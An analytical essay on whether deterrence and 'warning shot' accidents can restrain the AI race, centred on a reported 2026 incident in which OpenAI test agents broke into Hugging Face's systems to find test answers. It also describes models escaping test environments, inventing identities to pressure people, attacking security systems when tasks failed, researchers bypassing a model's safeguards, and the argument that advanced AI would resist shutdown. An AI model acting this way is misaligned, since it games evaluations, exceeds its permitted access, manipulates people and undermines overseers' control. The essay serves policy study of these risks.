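Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values. Nuclear weapons put every country's cities at risk if its government misbehaved. Gunitsky argues that a misaligned AI can't be deterred this way, because it has no territory, population or industry to threaten. He asks how anyone could have deterred the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

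People could try to deter the system by threatening to switch it off. Gunitsky argues that this would work only if the system foresees the punishment and cares about continuing to exist, and it is unclear whether a program that can be copied to another server would care. Rendall and colleagues think an advanced system would resist being switched off whatever its goals, since it could not achieve them afterwards. If so, the threat would matter to the system, but it might also give the system a reason to act before people could switch it off.

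MAIM is meant to deter governments and companies, which have plenty to lose, so this does not refute it. But deterrence can stop only what somebody chooses to do. A government that is fully deterred from making a bid for dominance could still lose control of a system it believed to be safe.

Gunitsky finds a better comparison in relations between governments and their armies. A ruler needs capable soldiers, but capable soldiers can seize power. Autocrats who fear a coup therefore promote officers for loyalty over competence, divide the command and restrict what units can tell each other, even though this leaves them weaker against foreign enemies. They give up strength in a rivalry because the danger from their own army grows with its strength. They have an unusually good reason, since a coup would remove them personally. A chief executive who sees losing control of AI as a disaster for humanity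 in general may not feel the same pressure.

### A weapon that earns its owner money

As in the early nuclear age, one country's mistake with AI could harm all the rivals, and no authority can compel them to be careful. The situation with AI may be better in one respect, because Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, whereas Stalin started his nuclear programme within weeks of Hiroshima. They warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

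The most important difference is the cost of restraint. Weapons programmes at the agency that maintains American warheads will cost $24.9 billion in the 2026 financial year, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, and the warheads earn nothing. A state can get what it wants from them for decades without using them, but a company that trained a powerful model and left it unused would have wasted its money. The superpowers kept building even though stopping would have saved them money, whereas AI developers would lose income every day they held back.

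Having AI is also much harder to separate from using it than with nuclear weapons. Vulnerability restrained the firing of missiles, which is a rare and unmistakable act. Developers use their models constantly, to serve customers and to build the next model, and any of those uses could add a little to the danger. AI has no obvious point at which more is useless, either. The Federation of American Scientists observes in The Washington Times (2026) that most nuclear powers have never seen a need for more than a few hundred warheads. Few companies, however, would turn down a better model because the one they have is good enough.

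Governments also have less time to learn about AI than they had with nuclear weapons. Brundage writes that the Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and confidence-building, and he warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Seventeen years passed between Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and another ten before the superpowers first limited their missile launchers.

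## What makes an accident change minds

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Many people who worry about AI hope an accident will frighten governments and companies in the same way while there is still time to slow down. Tan predicts that such a warning shot would not slow the race, because players in a very close race deploy AI no matter how bad a disaster would be. But real decision-makers are unsure how dangerous AI is and what their rivals will do, and an accident could change their minds about both.

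### From accident to restraint

A warning shot has to work through five steps. Something goes wrong, people blame AI for it, they raise their estimate of the danger, they turn against further AI development, and someone has a workable policy ready while the public is still paying attention. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the whole chain would succeed only 17% of the time.

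Researchers in AI governance have turned this chain into eight conditions. The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave room for prevention. It has to be visceral, and sudden enough that people experience it as a single moment. It has to be unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted gives people no reason to reconsider. People have to attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It has to cause a backlash against AI development, and a policy response with well-placed supporters has to be available. The researchers applied these conditions to pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

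A company that becomes convinced of the danger may still not slow down. If it blames a careless competitor for the accident, the saviour premium in Tan's model gives it a reason to speed up.

An accident could also help without teaching anyone much about AI, by building the trust that a coordination game requires. If Washington and Beijing both see the same disaster, and each knows the other saw it, each has more reason to think the other is reconsidering. A secret report with the same information would not have this effect.

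### An attack on a pipeline or power grid

Suppose criminals or a hostile state use AI agents to shut down a fuel pipeline or power grid for several days. The eight conditions give a mixed picture:

| Condition | Would the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely | Yes. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 without modern AI, and in 2025 an AI agent did most of the work in a spying campaign. |
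| Timely | Probably, since such an attack does not require superintelligence. |
| Visceral | Yes, if it disrupts daily life for long enough. |
| Sudden | Perhaps not, if people have got used to smaller attacks. |
| Unexpected | Only if the damage or the AI's skill is extraordinary, since experts have warned of such attacks for years. |
| Attributed to AI | Probably, since AI agents often leave traces such as inhumanly fast changes to code. |
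| Backlash | Unlikely. |
| Response available | Only if someone has prepared one. |

People react more to the disruption an attack causes than to the technical skill behind it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping and drivers queued for petrol. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated, yet they made little lasting impression on people outside the security profession because electricity came back within hours.

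The backlash is the step in the chain most likely to fail. AI that can break into a network can also find and repair its weaknesses, so the obvious response to an AI-assisted attack is to buy better AI for defence. Anthropic made this argument after it discovered the 2025 spying campaign, in which hackers used its model. The argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker if attacks kept succeeding. Also, if a hostile state were responsible, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

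Military AI would probably cause even less backlash. Officers who see AI make their targeting several times faster will want more of it, and the public may prefer losing robots to losing soldiers. A pandemic would cause plenty of fear, but its link to AI could be very hard to prove. The virus might show no sign of how someone had designed it, and an AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer to hide them.

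### How much an event should teach

How far an accident should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if AI is dangerous than if it is not. In the form of odds, the rule is

odds after the event = odds before it × (chance of the event if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the event if it is not).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI. That is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The table gives three possible events, with invented probabilities:

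| Event | Chance if AI is uncontrollable | Chance if it is controllable | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminals use AI to shut down a pipeline | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| An AI agent breaks out of a test environment | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| An AI system copies itself to outside servers and evades shutdown for weeks | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The calculation does not depend on the number of victims. The attack on the pipeline might do far more harm than the escape from the test environment, but it would be almost no evidence about whether people can control AI, because criminals would use AI whether or not people could control it. The attack would be much better evidence about the danger of misuse.

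The same rule applies when no accident happens. Given the probabilities in the table, if the escape from the test environment never occurs, the observer's belief should fall from 10% to 3.6%. People who wait for a warning shot may therefore feel safer with every year without one, which is reasonable only if dangerous AI would show visible warning signs.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think an accident would not change minds. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down in time. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, so developers could treat it as a problem with that system. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to build a biological weapon, a company might say that a smarter AI would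 have seen through the trick.

Small incidents should add up to a large change in belief. If the observer saw ten independent incidents, each only 1.2 times as likely if AI is uncontrollable as if it is controllable, their belief that it is uncontrollable should rise from 10% to 41%. But people often compare each incident with the last one and find it only slightly worse. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and they think humanity has responded with indifference.

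That may be too harsh, because many of those tests were contrived and a model might have been playing a role. An observer who thinks researchers could get such behaviour from a harmless model should learn little from it. Whether dismissing the results was a mistake depends on how convincing the tests were.

### What sceptics said would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The researchers also asked them how future events would affect their estimates. Over the debate, the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried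 expert went from 25% to 20%.

The participants also estimated how likely various disasters were by 2030, and how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened. These are the median answers:

| Disaster caused by AI by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the disaster | Sceptics: existential risk if it happens | Worried experts: chance of the disaster | Worried experts: existential risk if it happens |
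|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One event with over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Two events of increasing size, ten-minute forecast | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Two events of increasing size, one-hour forecast | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

In the last two rows, the second event kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion in damage. For a disaster of that size, the sceptics' estimate rose to 0.32% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and to 1.3% when they spent about an hour. Online discussions of the study have given the figure as 0.25%, which is the sceptics' estimate for the smaller disaster in the first row.

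By the rule for updating odds, a rise from 0.10% to 0.25% means the sceptics thought the smaller disaster was 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for an existential catastrophe as in one that is not. A rise to 1.3% means they thought the larger disaster was 13 times as likely. The exact figures are not very reliable because each group had only 11 people.

Some of this caution follows from the sceptics' starting point. Someone who gives the smaller disaster a 3% chance and existential catastrophe only 0.10% cannot consistently put the risk above 3.3% after that disaster, because this scenario alone would then account for more than the whole 0.10%. But if the larger disaster has only a 0.25% chance, an estimate of up to 40% after it would be consistent, and the sceptics chose to stay far below that.

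The forecasters may have expected people to react well to a disaster. A forecast of what will happen by 2100 combines the evidence from the disaster with a guess about how governments would respond. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a limited warning shot could lower the risk if it caused enough alarm. Perhaps for the same reason, the worried experts' one-hour forecasts put the risk at 17% if the two disasters happened and 23% if they did not. Their ten-minute forecasts went the other way. A small change in someone's estimate is therefore weak evidence that the person would oppose restraint, because they may expect restraint to follow the disaster.

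A low estimate of the risk can also justify a strong response. If existential catastrophe meant the death of all 8 billion people, a rise from 0.1% to 1.3% would add about 96 million expected deaths. The sceptic who thought a warning shot could lower the risk also argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

The groups also disagreed about whom to believe. The sceptics would have raised their median estimate to 1% if top forecasters came to put the risk at 5% or more. If leading safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried experts would have cut theirs to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not have changed. After a real accident, people might wait for experts they already trust to interpret it, and those experts may disagree. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*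 adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they hardly live in the same reality.

These answers predate the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. In 2023 the median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The escape does not by itself meet that description, but sceptics would probably give a higher number if asked again.

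### Reactors, genes and viruses

Past accidents are a better guide to how people react than people's own predictions are. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and caused no known deaths, but the public was ready to be alarmed. An organised movement already opposed nuclear power, and *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened in cinemas 12 days earlier.

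American utilities then stopped ordering reactors for about three decades. The accident contributed, but the main reasons were economic. Orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities could also burn coal instead. They still finished many of the reactors they had paid for, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990.

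The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Countries reacted differently. Italy, which got less than 5% of its electricity from nuclear power, voted against it in 1987 and had closed its reactors by 1990. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, raised the nuclear share of its electricity from about 65% in 1985 to 75% in 1990. Ukraine was so short of power that it kept running a reactor at the Chernobyl plant until December 2000.

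Everyone had seen the same accident, so differences in information cannot explain much of why countries responded differently. The cost of doing without nuclear power explains more, though national politics also mattered.

Three Mile Island did lead to another kind of restraint. Within nine months, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The scholar Joseph Rees later described the companies as hostages of each other, because another accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all. Insurers also charged badly rated plants more, so each company bore some of the cost of its own risk. But most of these companies had local monopolies, so unlike AI companies, they could slow down for safety without losing customers to a faster competitor.

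Biologists restrained themselves before any accident had happened. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant.

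At that point, the biologists were giving up very little. They postponed some experiments for a few months and could do other research in the meantime, and there was no industry to object. By 1978, scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and companies were competing to sell such products. The government began to relax the rules at about the same time, and most experiments were exempt by the early 1980s. But the estimated danger fell as the value rose, because tests had found that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and the feared diseases had not appeared. The case therefore does not show that money overcame caution, or what would have happened if the value and the estimated danger had both risen.

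COVID-19 suggests that economic value doesn't explain every response to a disaster. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but governments have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and left its rules on sharing dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines for later talks.

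Yudkowsky and Soares point to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They argue that a ban would have done little harm, because few researchers do this work and its benefits have been negligible. Its defenders think it could help predict natural outbreaks, but no large industry depends on it. Yet most of the world still allowed it in August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Scientists could not agree whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the question became a political dispute. Even a restriction that would do little harm can fail if people disagree about what caused the disaster.

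AI looks harder to restrain than these technologies because it is already valuable and becoming more so. But companies and governments could stop building more powerful models and keep the ones they have. For most customers, this year's model is the best substitute for next year's, so they would lose much less from a pause than from giving up AI. A company or state that wants to get ahead of its rivals would still have a reason to build more powerful models, since older ones would do little to give it a lead.

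### How a scare can speed up a race

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it was sudden and visible, and its rocket showed that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. The United States responded by speeding up. Within a year it had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had approved large sums for science education.

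Americans also began to fear a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States. The scare had made Americans overestimate their rival as well as compete harder.

Sputnik met most of the conditions for a warning shot, but Americans saw the threat as the Soviet Union rather than rocket technology. An AI accident could also direct fear at a rival, because a system that does something alarming has also done something impressive. The investor Marc Andreessen was not asking for a pause when he called DeepSeek's newly released R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

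Under the offset condition, the effect of an accident depends on how much it changes a company's estimates of both the danger and the value of AI. In the earlier example, a company that could gain $10 billion by racing expected to lose only $5 billion from the added risk of catastrophe, so it raced. An accident that triples its estimate of the added risk would raise the expected loss to $15 billion and make the company hold back. But if the accident also convinces the company that it could gain $20 billion by racing, it will still race.

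What people learn from an accident matters more than how much it frightens them. If a model damages its owner's business, AI looks less valuable as well as more dangerous, which should encourage restraint. But generals who see a model break into well-defended foreign computers may want a similar one, because the break-in shows its military value.

### Preparing for the moment

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that crises open brief "windows" for new policies, which benefit people who already have a proposal. Congress had argued over oil spill bills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. The act required new tankers to have double hulls and made their owners liable for more of the damage, but it did not require anyone to stop using oil.

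The prepared response doesn't have to fit the event. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them wanted to beforehand. But companies and armed forces can also prepare, and a request for more money to build defensive AI is easier to grant than a request for an international ban.

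Some campaigners for a pause call the hope for warning shots a myth, and find it callous to wish for a disaster. They imagine an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it has concluded that they would be better off dead. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped paying attention. The campaigners therefore want to explain the danger to the public now, so that people recognise an AI accident when one happens.

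People who favour preparing specific policies agree that this work is necessary, but would also keep draft laws ready and build relationships with officials who may need them at short notice. Governments and companies could go further and agree in advance on which events would make them stop. Amodei has said that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. That leaves a lot of room to argue about whether any particular event provides strong enough evidence. Many safety researchers once expected that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to halt development. When an Anthropic experiment found a model doing something similar in 2024, they disagreed about whether it counted.

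A precise trigger would be harder to redefine afterwards, and if rivals had agreed on the same one, each would know what the other was supposed to do. But too narrow a trigger could miss the accident that happens. A trigger also helps only if the accident teaches people what to change. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced its probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually cannot trace bad behaviour to a cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This difficulty is a good argument for stopping after a serious accident, but it also makes it easier for companies to promise a quick fix, because nobody can show that the fix has failed.

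Minds may change without an accident. A politician who takes the risk of extinction seriously has a personal reason to act before anyone dies, which was not true of most industrial hazards. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and it drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many readers were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The post was sudden and clearly about AI, and the anger was directed at the companies building it. But readers could not see the danger for themselves, so they had to decide whether to believe the people describing it.

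## What governments and companies did after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI took days to notice.

The breach let the public judge the danger from an actual event rather than from experts' estimates. That makes it a good test of whether visible danger leads to restraint, but an imperfect one, because OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and soon drew investigators' interest, both of which could also have affected its decisions. In the following months, executives proposed limits on AI, officials made inquiries, and companies changed what they trained and released. The companies' changes are the best evidence of restraint, because the companies gave something up to make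 them.

### Earlier warnings that changed little

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several earlier incidents that could have caused alarm but mostly did not:

| When it happened or became public | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. | Front-page news, then a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
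| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. | Little coverage |
| April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages. | Little notice, since the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document |
| May 2026 | The security firm Dragos reported that Claude had picked out a Mexican water utility's control systems as a target without being asked to. | Little coverage |
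| July 2026 | The security firm Sysdig described the first known ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. | Coverage in a few specialist outlets |

Digital Spirits suggests that people took the July breach seriously partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI itself said it mattered. An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety" (Fortune, 2026). But presentation cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic published a dedicated announcement about the Chinese hacking campaign, and the story made the front pages, yet the sense of urgency was gone within a month.

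Nobody ordered the Hugging Face attack, whereas in most of the earlier cases a human attacker had started the operation and could be blamed. An attack that nobody ordered is better evidence that developers cannot control their systems. The escape in April had no human instigator either, but it had no victim. An incident may get attention only if it has a victim and no human instigator, though with so few cases several other explanations fit equally well. The earlier incidents may also have prepared officials to take the next one seriously.

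After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and Meta disclosed another in August. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the UK's AI Security Institute said that Mythos had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. Companies that looked for such incidents found them, so there may be many more that nobody has noticed or reported.

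### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Collecting that many signatures takes time, so the breach may have drawn attention to the letter more than it prompted people to write it.

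Amodei published a three-part plan for regulating the industry in September, and Altman and Musk welcomed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. Support from a rival such as Musk is weak evidence of impartiality, since followers benefit when a leader slows down.

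In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and on whether they are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

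Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

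OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies had not agreed on a limit, but they were discussing how to measure one.

The companies gave up little by making these proposals, which would bind nobody until governments or rivals acted. The proposals may still be sincere. In a coordination game, a company that would slow down with its rivals but not alone will keep racing while it asks for a common rule. OpenAI gives this reason, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. But a company that never intended to slow down could say the same thing, so the proposals are weak evidence of restraint.

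Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already voluntarily applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successor. The proposed law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If the two rules are comparable, Anthropic accepts on its own only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

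The proposals met resistance in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, which adds that nobody seems willing to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

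Sacks has a point, because a rich company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor can. That is a reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it does not show that the danger is small.

### The June order and the response to the breach

The US government took its most forceful action of the year a month before the breach, against a different company. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

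Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government had not published the order, which makes its reasons hard to assess.

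The order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its new models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

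Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the Amazon report. But if its tests were right, the danger only partly explains the order, because anyone could get the same capability elsewhere. The order also singled out foreigners and did not forbid Anthropic from training stronger models. It looks at least as much like an attempt to protect a national advantage as a response to a shared danger.

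The Hugging Face breach was much more serious, but the official response was milder. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which it announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Lawmakers also worked on a bill for an "AI Kill Switch".

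The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, does not appear to have opened an inquiry into the breach. OpenAI also does not appear to have received an order like Anthropic's. In August, it delayed its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. It informed the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

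A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that helped investigate the breach, testified that about 700 of roughly 10,000 agents had taken part. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

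Much of the discussion was about liability. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman, suggested that AI companies should pay for any damage they cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing law might cover some cases, but that criminal law is hard to apply to an autonomous system because prosecutors usually have to prove human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody was careless. Ohm's proposal would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody.

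The day before the hearing, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It wants the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

By early December, the cost of the breach to OpenAI, through subpoenas, lawsuits or liability rules, was still mostly a threat. Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response, and on 3 December Parekh asked who would write the rules in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses. But less than five months had gone by since the breach, and even the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

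### Selling a model without its most dangerous skills

Companies had begun to limit releases before July. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said the model's hacking ability had improved too sharply for a general release. In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better it was in practice at finding them.

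Danger is therefore a good explanation for the April decision. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model before any government ordered it to. It could also expect blame, and perhaps lawsuits, if a customer used the model in an attack, so concern for the public and concern for the company would have led to the same choice.

The restriction ended when Anthropic found a way to sell most of the model's abilities without the dangerous ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block hacking requests. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests too. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, which it said hurt its dealings with customers.

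OpenAI did something similar with Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Companies lose relatively little from this kind of restraint, because most customers want help with programming or office work and not with breaking into computers, so even a moderate danger makes it worthwhile. If companies can keep separating the dangerous capabilities from the ordinary ones, the danger could grow a great deal without making them delay the rest of a model for long.

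However, limits on customers don't restrict what a model does inside the company that built it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only.

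A company that withholds a model from sale loses revenue, but it may keep most of its position in the race if it uses the model to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A stronger model kept internal could even worry rivals more, because they cannot see what it can do.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

Long before the breach, OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

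Some safety experts thought the breach showed that OpenAI already had such a model, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Platformer asked the company whether its promise applied and got no answer. But within weeks Astra raised the same question, and OpenAI responded in steps:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | It disclosed its part in the breach and announced stricter controls that would slow its research. |
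| 7 August | It said it could not rule out that Astra was critical, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. |
| 18 August | It disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run that it had held back. |
| 1 September | It declared Astra critical and its safeguards good enough for release. |

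Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls. Read strictly, though, the promise applies to a model that has reached the critical level, and only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had specified those safeguards by the time it declared Astra critical, 25 days after it first raised the possibility.

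OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that it complied. But it also wrote the safeguards, tested them and decided they were sufficient. The promise was fairly precise about when development should stop, but it let the company decide when it could resume.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for that decision. The company set traps in the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the breach, tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

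This is a large improvement, but a clean record in tests cannot rule out rare failures. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, about 300 agents would misbehave in a run of 10,000, the number in the July test. Astra might also have recognised the traps. OpenAI found in its investigation that the agents in July had spent a lot of effort reasoning about how the test would be graded.

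OpenAI is now revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that much of it dates back to 2023, and OpenAI has good reason to add lessons from an incident that the old version did not prevent. But when a company rewrites a promise just as it starts to limit what the company can do, rivals have less reason to rely on the next one. OpenAI seems to recognise the need for outside rules, and has said that it and others need shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

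### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's slowdown delayed the large training run by up to 40 days. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI slowed down without any promise from its rivals to do the same, which a company that faced only a shared danger would have little reason to do.

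Much of this danger fell on OpenAI itself. The agents had crashed one of its services and gained full control of one of its research clusters. A second breach could have led to more lawsuits or spoiled the share sale that Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* mentions. OpenAI could also lower this risk by holding back alone, whatever its rivals did.

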